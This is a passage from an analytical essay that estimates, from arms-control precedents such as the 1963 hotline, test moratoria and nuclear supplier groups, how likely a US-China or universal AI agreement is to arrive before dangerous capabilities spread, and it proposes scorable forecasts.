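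Scher and colleagues accept that their plan has several drawbacks, including lost benefits, the end of the American lead and a risk that governments misuse the monitoring, but argue that a 10% chance of extinction would justify them. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or expects researchers to make superintelligence safe in time, has no reason to accept the rest of the plan. The draft also lets existing chips keep running under supervision, so a country that openly broke the agreement would have its equipment ready, like the state in Baruch's warning that seized an atomic plant.

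The draft depends on speed. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they think the delay would last perhaps a couple of years. They also warn that delay weakens the agreement, because chips will spread and states may build secret facilities. Once a dangerous model exists, the coalition would have to control the use of models as well as their training.

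The central figure for the length of weapons talks, including failed and unfinished ones, is five years. If AI talks took that long, then at the same threefold yearly rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would by the end achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today (3⁵ is 243), more than ten times the computation used to train GPT-4. To hold the permitted capability at today's level, negotiators would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the point where the current draft requires any approval. Drafters could instead write a formula into the treaty that lowers the limit each year, though states would then argue about the formula.

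Scher and colleagues know that the political will for a treaty does not exist, but they want a text ready in case leaders change their minds. They propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions later. Preparing a text early fits Bennett's finding that technical work often precedes successful talks by years. A ready text can shorten the drafting, but not the wait for governments to want a treaty, which has usually been the longest stage.

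### How a limit on AI would end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines when states should relax a similar limit on training. Finke assumes that the NATO members and China sign, that the United States is about seven months ahead, and that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Signatories would have no way to switch off one another's data centres, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The assumed signatories do not include Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, which make many of the components that advanced chips need, though Finke expects them to press others to join.

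None of the arms and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, defines exactly when it will have achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. For AI, Finke recommends a limit that lasts for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. An expert council might decide when to relax the limit, but governments could object that outsiders were overruling them.

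A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, after four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months. That would give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Four months is shorter than the notice required in about 72% of a sample of 86 agreements. The landmine and test-ban treaties require six months.

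The agreements that Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff studied suggest that an end date might also speed up the talks. But, as Finke notes, companies could spend the fixed period preparing for a rush at the end.

### The hotline and the accident convention

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Khrushchev. The United States proposed a direct link that December, and the two governments signed a memorandum to set it up on 20 June 1963, eight months after the crisis. The line, which used teleprinters rather than telephones, opened on 30 August. The two governments first used it in a crisis during the Middle East war of June 1967.

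The memorandum was legally binding, but President Kennedy did not need the Senate's consent to sign it. Each side promised only to maintain its end of the line and deliver messages promptly to its leader, and the memorandum did not limit any weapons. It needed no inspectors because neither side had anything to hide or lose, and a failure would be obvious at once.

A closer precedent for reporting AI incidents came after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish instruments had picked up the fallout. Governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in a few weeks that summer, adopted it on 26 September and brought it into force a month later. The convention is legally binding and was unusually fast for a multilateral treaty. It requires states to report accidents that could send radiation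 across a border, but it does not require them to make their reactors safer, and they may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

### Moratoria

In a moratorium, a state announces that it will stop doing something for the time being, without having to agree on a text with other states. The Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests on 31 March 1958, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with two days' public warning. That October it set off the largest bomb anyone has tested.

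The pauses of 1991 and 1992 held up much better. The United States stopped testing only after Congress passed a law, a year after the Soviet announcement. These pauses helped lead to the 1996 treaty, but a state could easily end its pause. France announced in June 1995 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb less than three months later.

Moratoria have also achieved part of what a treaty would have. There is still no treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all announced by 1996 that they had stopped producing it. They had more than they needed after the Cold War. India and Pakistan, which had no such surplus, continued production.

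A more recent case began in November 2021, when Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile and scattered debris across busy orbits. Five months later the United States said that it would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than 30 countries followed. Russia and China did not. The United States gave up little by promising this, because it had already shown that it could destroy a satellite with a missile.

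Other states can watch for nuclear explosions with seismometers and for satellite debris with radar, so they can partly verify a testing moratorium without inspectors. This is why moratoriums suit tests better than stockpiles.

### The three supplier groups

India's nuclear test of May 1974 used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London the following spring and agreed on common export rules by January 1976, 20 months after the test. The group grew to 15, revised the rules in September 1977 and published them in 1978. Known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it now has 48 members. Its rules are not legally binding, but they require most buyers to accept IAEA inspections, so the group relies on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's verification system.

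The Australia Group began after UN investigators confirmed in March 1984 that Iraq was using chemical weapons. Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. Several governments tightened their export rules, and Australia invited them to coordinate. Fifteen countries first met in Brussels in June 1985, 15 months after the UN report and almost 12 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The group started too late to stop Iraq, which was already making its own mustard gas and nerve agents.

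The Missile Technology Control Regime was much slower. President Reagan ordered work on missile exports in November 1982, and the seven largest Western economies announced their common rules in April 1987. This took four and a half years partly because missiles use much of the same technology as satellite-launch rockets, and several allies wanted to sell those rockets. The members agreed on a strong presumption against exporting any missile that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

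All three groups decide by consensus and leave each government to issue its own licences. None has inspectors or penalties, so members can bend the rules when they want to. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. In 2020 the United States decided on its own to treat slower drones as less sensitive than the missile rules implied. The groups also cannot bind sellers outside them, such as North Korea, which exported ballistic missiles to several countries through the 1980s and 1990s. They probably made weapons programmes more expensive and slowed some of them, but buyers with time and money found other routes.

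| Agreement | Trigger | Agreed | Months | Legal force | Members | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test moratorium | Soviet halt, March 1958 | November 1958 | 7 | None | 3 | Seismometers and air samples |
| Hotline | Cuban crisis, October 1962 | June 1963 | 8 | Binding | 2 | Not needed |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Indian test, May 1974 | January 1976 | 20 | None | 7, now 48 | IAEA inspections of buyers |
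| Australia Group | UN report on Iraq, March 1984 | June 1985 | 15 | None | 15, now over 40 | None |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Reagan's order, November 1982 | April 1987 | 53 | None | 7, now 35 | None |
| Nuclear accident convention | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | 5 | Binding | Open to all | Radiation monitors |
| Second test moratorium | Soviet halt, October 1991 | October 1992 | 12 | None | 4 | Seismometers |
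| Anti-satellite tests | Russian test, November 2021 | April 2022 | 5 | None | 1, later over 30 | Radar |

The faster agreements in the table took a median of ten months, compared with 12 years from first proposal to entry into force for the nine weapons treaties. This comparison overstates the speed advantage of the faster forms, because each is timed from a trigger, usually an alarming event, while the treaty figure includes years in which nothing alarming happened. The table also leaves out failed attempts. American and Soviet officials opened talks on restraining arms sales in 1977, but the talks collapsed within about a year. The five permanent members of the Security Council tried again in 1991, but China withdrew the next year after Washington agreed to sell fighter aircraft to Taiwan.

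### Which of these do the AI measures resemble?

The US-China incident channel looks most like the hotline, and the two governments agreed on it faster. The hotline was working ten weeks after the signature. The same period after the Washington summit ended in early December 2026, and by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would answer messages on the new channel. The hotline also had a simpler job, because leaders knew what a nuclear crisis was. Officials using the AI channel will have to decide whether a stolen model or a misbehaving agent warrants a message. The accident convention dealt with this problem by defining a reportable accident, and Washington and Beijing could do the same for AI incidents without limiting anyone's models.

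A channel between the United States and China has failed before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon on a line that had existed for 15 years. Equipment and procedures matter less than both governments' willingness to use them when relations are bad.

The understanding on human control of military AI resembles a moratorium on nuclear testing in that it rests on leaders' statements and either side could drop it overnight. But the testing moratoriums were credible because seismometers on other continents could detect a test, whereas nobody outside a command post can see whether a person approved a strike.

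Export controls on advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent of the supplier groups, since a few companies in a few countries make the chips and the machines that produce them. The nuclear group had a large advantage because both superpowers belonged to it and neither wanted more nuclear states, whereas China is the main target of the chip controls. A group that included China could instead try to keep the most dangerous models from third parties. It would have to stop Chinese companies from publishing their model weights, because a supplier group cannot control goods that anyone can download.

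None of the AI measures yet amounts to a moratorium on training. A moratorium would be the quickest limit to announce, and rivals could check part of it, since a large training run needs a data centre that draws a noticeable amount of power. But they could not tell from power use whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers with an old one. For that, they would need the kind of access that MIRI's draft requires.

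## Estimating the chance that an AI agreement arrives in time

Weapons treaties take about five years to negotiate once talks begin, if the count includes talks that failed or never finished. An AI capability gets beyond its first developers within months. On those figures alone a rule would almost never arrive in time, but governments can start talking before a capability exists, and some kinds of agreement take far less than five years. A short formula puts these possibilities together:

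chance of an agreement in time = q × P(T < H + D)

T is the negotiating time, from the start of formal talks to an agreed text. H is the head start, from the start of those talks to the first appearance of the capability. D is the spread time, from that first appearance until the capability is out of the agreement's reach. P(T < H + D) is the probability that the text is agreed before the capability is out of reach. The last input, q, is the chance that serious talks begin at all.

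### The procedure

1. Name the capability in terms that somebody could test. "Superintelligence" is too vague. "Builds working attacks on an up-to-date browser without human help" is specific enough.
2. Name the key states and the form of agreement.
3. Choose the reference class, and a second one as a check, before looking at any durations.
4. Set T from that class, with its failed and unfinished cases included.
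5. Set D by deciding which stage of spread would defeat the agreement. For a ban on possession, that is the first open-weight release.
6. Set H by subtracting the expected start of formal talks from the expected date of the capability. If the talks will start later than the capability appears, H is negative.
7. Set q and multiply.

It helps to leave q until last. Because q has the least evidence behind it, it is the easiest input to adjust half-consciously until the answer looks right.

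### A trial run

Suppose T has a median of four years and a 90% range of two to eight, as in Guest's estimate for an agreement between the United States and China. Suppose D has a median of one year. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, suits both because durations cannot be negative and a few are very long. The standard deviation of ln(T) is then ln(8/2) ÷ (2 × 1.645), or 0.42. Suppose the standard deviation of ln(D) is 0.5.

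With no head start, the agreement arrives in time only if T is shorter than D, that is, if ln T − ln D is below zero. This difference has a mean of ln 4 − ln 1 = 1.39 and a standard deviation of √(0.42² + 0.5²) = 0.65. Zero is 2.12 standard deviations below the mean, so under a normal distribution the agreement has about a 2% chance of arriving in time.

If the capability takes a median of three years to spread, the mean difference falls to ln(4/3) = 0.29, or 0.44 standard deviations from zero, and the chance that an agreement arrives in time rises to 33%.

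With a three-year head start and a typical spread time of one year, the chance that an agreement arrives in time has no simple formula, because a fixed number plus a lognormal variable is not lognormal. Averaging over the possible values of D gives 52%. This is close to a half because three years plus the typical D of one year equals the median of T.

| Median D | H | P(T < H + D) | Multiplied by q = 0.4 |
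|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | 2% | 0.7% |
| 3 years | None | 33% | 13% |
| 1 year | 3 years | 52% | 21% |

In this example, starting three years early does more good than a capability that takes three times as long to spread.

### Values that the evidence supports

Guest's range for negotiating time is too narrow. It implies that 95% of talks finish within eight years, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate from the 15 attempts to limit weapons since 1945 is only 69%. A standard deviation of 1 in the natural log of negotiating time fits that record better, and gives a 90% range from about a fifth of the median to five times the median.

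The median depends on the form of agreement. For the seven of the 15 attempts that sought inspections to the end, the same method gives a median of eight years, and none produced a treaty in under 2.6 years. For a deal between two countries, Guest's four years is a reasonable central estimate. New START took less than a year, while its 1991 predecessor, START, took nine years of intermittent talks, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Nonbinding or modest agreements, such as the hotline and the supplier groups, took a median of ten months from the event that prompted them, with a log spread of about 0.8.

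Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the most advanced models, three to seven months, are probably too low. An estimate with a median of six months and a 90% range of about three to 14 months covers most of them. Rivals catch up sooner. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, 49 forecasters put the American lead over China in AI on 1 January 2027 at about two months on each of three measures.

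**Head start.** At the pace METR measured, the length of task that AI models can complete rises tenfold each year. Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours, so 270-hour tasks are about a year away, and 27,000-hour tasks, each some 13 years of one person's work, are three years away. The trend could easily change. If it continues, diplomats who want a three-year head start would have to agree today on limits for systems that can complete tasks a thousand times longer than current models can. Each year without talks shortens the head start by a year. One year is a realistic central estimate, and three is optimistic.

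Guest's 40% chance of talks applies only if leaders and the public have become badly alarmed about AI and advocates push hard. That level of alarm does not exist yet. President Trump rejected worldwide AI rules on the day of the Shenzhen summit (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). If the chance of such alarm in the next year or so is one in three, the chance of talks that follow from it is about 13%. Adding a little for talks that start without it puts q at 15% for the United States and China. The one-in-three figure is a judgement, and doubling it would roughly double the final answer.

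### Three forms of agreement

The universal treaty would limit AI training everywhere and include inspections. It needs agreement from the same two governments and many others, so its q should be well below 15%, perhaps 5%.

Washington and Beijing already took the basic step for a nonbinding agreement in September, when they agreed to set up an incident channel. It is still uncertain whether the two governments will publish rules on which AI incidents they must report to each other. Talks on this are scheduled, but no session has been publicly confirmed, so a probability of q = 0.5 seems fair.

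| Form | Median T (90% range) | P with H = 0 | P with H = 1 year | P with H = 3 years | q | q × P, H = 1 year | q × P, H = 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty with verification | 8 years (1.5 to 41) | Under 1% | 5% | 21% | 0.05 | 0.3% | 1% |
| US-China agreement with limits | 4 years (0.8 to 21) | 3% | 17% | 45% | 0.15 | 3% | 7% |
| Nonbinding channel with published rules | 10 months (3 to 37) | 29% | 77% | 96% | 0.5 | 39% | 48% |

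In the US-China row with a one-year head start, H + D is typically 1.5 years. A lognormal T with a median of four years falls below that 16% of the time. Averaging over the possible values of D raises this to 17%, and multiplying by 0.15 gives 2.6%.

These figures cover only the time to an agreed text. The nine completed weapons treaties took a median of 2.8 more years to enter into force. Even with a three-year head start, adding that delay cuts the universal treaty's P from 21% to about 1%. Guest thought governments would probably follow a signed deal within six months, which would make P 17%. Much of the universal treaty's small chance therefore depends on states obeying it before it enters into force. The model text also relies on states acting quickly after entry into force, since it gives parties 120 days to find every sizeable cluster of AI chips and move it into monitored buildings.

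The third row is much higher because setting up a channel doesn't require either government to give up anything it wants. A channel also doesn't limit any capability, so the 39% and the 3% are chances of different achievements, and averaging them into one "chance of AI cooperation" would make no sense.

### How the estimate goes wrong

The calculation treats T and D as independent, but they probably aren't. Slow spread can go with short talks, because a capability that needs rare equipment is easier to inspect. It can also go with long talks, because the holder has more to give up. In the trial run without a head start, a correlation of −0.5 between the logarithms of T and D raises P from 2% to 4%, and a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to 0.1%. The effect is proportionally smaller when P is nearer 50%. In the version with a three-year spread time, the same correlations change P from 33% to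 36% and 27%, respectively.

Governments can also lengthen D by agreeing to a standstill while they negotiate, like the pause in nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961. If a standstill kept new AI capabilities from spreading for a median of three years instead of six months, the US-China figure with no head start would rise from 3% to 40%, almost as high as with a three-year head start. But a standstill is itself an agreement, so it would need its own q.

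**A shock can shorten T.** Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which several alarming AI events in the late 2020s persuade the American government that it has lost control of the race and must reach a joint regime with China. If that alarm halves the median T to two years, P with a one-year head start is 40%. Multiplying by Guest's 0.4 for q after the alarm gives 16%. If the alarm has a one-in-three chance of happening, the total is just under 6%, including a small contribution from cases without an alarm. That is about twice the original 3%. Nearly all of it comes from the case with the alarm, so a forecast of a US-China deal depends mostly on how likely it is that something frightens both governments.

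If the capability itself causes the shock, the head start is gone by the time talks open, so P falls to 11% and the total to under 2%. The estimate may also count shocks twice, because several of the weapons talks behind the original T followed shocks.

A capability can also arrive before negotiators agree on limits, as self-targeting drones did while diplomats were still discussing autonomous weapons. A forecaster who predicted an agreement before a named capability should count that as a miss, not switch to the next capability. Drafters can reduce the problem by making limits adjustable. In the model text, the head of a new inspection agency could lower the limits on training immediately in an emergency, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of a 15-member council approved it. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats on that council but no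 veto. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto in 1946, so negotiating this clause would probably use up some of the time it is meant to save.

A treaty can also arrive without the key states, as the landmine ban did. The second row of the table needs no correction for this, because both key states are parties by definition. Anyone who takes T from the full list of 15 attempts should first decide whether a treaty signed by 100 states, but not by the United States or China, would count as a success.

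The estimate depends heavily on the reference class, which makes it easy to pick one that suits a conclusion. Suppose H + D comes to three years and q is 0.4. The nine completed treaties give 78% × 0.4, or 31%. All 15 attempts give 20%. Leaving out the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons gives 14%, and counting those three as unfinished gives 12%. An advocate of talks and a sceptic could each do the arithmetic correctly and get the answer they wanted. Choosing the class before calculating, and reporting at least one alternative result beside the main one, guards against this.

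Policy experts also disagree about which class applies. Chris McGuire, an official in the Biden administration, wants the US-China dialogue to aim at modest constraints on both countries' AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would treat a dialogue on reducing risks as an arms control negotiation. If Brookings is right about the dialogue's purpose, it should be compared with the hotline and the nuclear accident convention, and the weapons treaties are little help in estimating how long it will take.

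### Is AI too different from past weapons?

Many writers think AI differs from earlier weapons, and most of them think it is harder to control. Hatz lists their reasons: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop it, experts disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and unpredictable.

Several of these differences matter less than they seem to. Private firms everywhere also make chemicals for civilian uses, and countries still agreed on the chemical convention, though the talks took longer. Private ownership and civilian use are therefore reasons for a longer T, which the universal row already has. Code is hard to detect, but the chips that train the largest models fill buildings, which are easier to detect. H and D already account for the speed of progress. Nobody in 1946 disputed what an atomic bomb could do, so the disagreement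 about AI's risks is the most important difference, and it affects q.

Dasdan makes the case using game theory, describing a dilemma in which each actor does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everybody held back. The paper compares AI governance with successful arms control on eight dimensions and judges AI less favourable on most of them. It also presents an index of how strongly different problems resist cooperation. Governing transformative AI gets the worst score in a group that includes climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. Dasdan calls the index a heuristic, so the ranking reflects the author's grading of each condition and is not a measurement.

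The theory also allows for lasting cooperation when the same players meet repeatedly, care enough about the future, and can detect and punish cheating. A few companies in two countries lead in AI, so they do meet repeatedly. Detection is the weak point, as it would be for a moratorium on training. Repeated meetings also do less to sustain cooperation if one side expects to win the race outright within a few years.

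An AI agreement may also be easier to reach than past weapons treaties. An uncontrolled AI system could harm the country that built it, so each side has a selfish reason for restraint that it lacked with its own bombs. Advanced chips also come from only a handful of factories. And major new technologies can make governments more open to ambitious proposals. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe's finding that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals for controlling nuclear technology that would normally have looked naive. Guest shortened the estimate of T for a similar reason.

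The atomic window is also the best evidence against that argument, because it opened under about the strongest pressure imaginable and closed without a treaty. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues trace the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the superpowers' mutual vulnerability, and think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. Some strategists think AI rivals could become mutually vulnerable early, because they could sabotage each other's data centres. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If they are right, q may rise sharply at some point, though threats of sabotage could just as easily end talks.

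AI could speed up an agreement by helping diplomats draft texts and design inspections, but the wait for talks to begin has usually delayed treaties longer than the drafting has.

On balance, the differences seem to justify a lower q and a wider distribution for T, but no change to the median beyond what the choice of class already makes. Hatz considers the nuclear comparison useful even where the two technologies differ, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

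### What forecasters think

The closest published forecast is on Metaculus, where in June 2026 144 forecasters gave a 9% chance that the US and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. The formula can answer the same question if a deadline replaces H + D. If talks opened in mid-2027, 18 months would remain, and a T with a median of four years has a 16% chance of being shorter than that. Multiplying by 0.15 gives about 2%, or 5% if the alarm scenario halves T.

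For the formula to give 9%, the chance of talks by mid-2027 would have to be 55% if the median T is four years, or 23% if it is two years. The 9% is more reasonable if "agreement" can mean a short text without inspections. The forecasts also covered a few more months than this calculation does.

An older Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, covers treaties that control or monitor AI development. In October 2024, the forecast was 20% for 2030, 30% for 2035 and 37% for 2040. By August 2025, with about 140 forecasters, it had fallen to 16% for 2030 and 25% for 2035. A nearly identical question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, asked about a treaty "signed by" both countries and had only 19 forecasters. In January 2025, its forecast was 35% for 2030, 59% for 2035 and 71% for 2040. Signing is easier than joining,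 so the second set should be higher, but the gap of more than 30 points for 2040 is too wide for that difference to explain.

Manifold's play-money market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* gave a 23% probability in March 2026 to a halt with serious enforcement by the end of 2033. If talks began within a year and left six years to finish, a two-country deal with a median T of four years would need a q of 35% to match that probability, and a treaty with inspections would need about 60%. Both values look too high for talks that would have to open so soon. The market was thinly traded, so a few enthusiasts could set its probability.

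Most named forecasters are pessimistic. In June, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. The team around Daniel Kokotajlo, who earlier wrote AI 2027, published the scenario AI 2040: Plan A in the summer of 2026. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises it as a verified deal between Washington and Beijing that delays superintelligence until 2040. The team presents the scenario as a recommendation. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, its members individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening and estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these estimates imply a 2% to 8% chance of a deal that happens and lasts a decade intact. Friedman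 objects that the scenario assumes the political change on which everything else depends, which in the terms used here means setting q to 1.

Old scenarios are useful for checking inputs. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* includes a scenario from a 2023 workshop in which the United States leads the world towards a treaty against training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. In it, China stays at least five years behind and only four organisations can build the best models. China is now only months behind, and the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed two years later was ten thousand times lower. A 2023 forecast that set D at five years would have been badly wrong, though it would have looked careful at the time.

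### Stating the forecast so that it can be scored

"An AI treaty is unlikely" can never be wrong. A forecast that can be scored needs a date, named parties, a test for the text and a probability, as in this one:

*By 31 December 2029, the United States and China will both have signed a written agreement, binding or not, that limits the training or release of AI models above a stated level: 5%.*

The 5% comes from the same inputs. If talks open by the middle of 2027, two and a half years remain. T falls below that 32% of the time, and 0.15 × 32% is 4.8%. What counts as an agreement must be defined in advance. Here, a joint statement without signatures does not count, and neither does a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons. The deadline must also be clear. The 2025 part of the Metaculus treaty question closed on 1 January 2025, so its "2030" means the end of 2029.

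The choice of scoring rule matters when probabilities are small. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the agreement happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural log of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both. If the agreement happens, forecasts of 3% and 0.3% get similar Brier scores, 0.94 and 0.99, although the first probability is ten times the second. Their logarithmic scores are further apart, at 3.5 and 5.8.

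A good score on a single unlikely event is very weak evidence of forecasting skill. When the 2025 part of the treaty question resolved as No, the Metaculus community earned 98.2 points out of 100 (Metaculus, 2024), roughly what anyone would have earned by forecasting 1% throughout. Its score relative to individual forecasters was only 1.0, so nearly all of them had made about the same forecast.

It is better to publish the inputs as separate forecasts, because several will resolve years before the final one:

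- By 31 December 2027, the United States and China will have opened talks under a published mandate to limit AI models: 15%.
- If they do, they will agree on a text within 30 months: 32%.
- An open-weight model will match the best closed model of December 2026, on Epoch AI's index, by the end of 2027: 92%.

The last figure is the chance that D is under a year, assuming a median of six months and a log spread of 0.5. If D turns out to be longer than a year, the assumed D was too short and the main estimate should go up. Conditional questions help for the same reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to answer many of its questions under specified scenarios of AI progress, so a surprise in the technology does not spoil the test of their judgement about governments.
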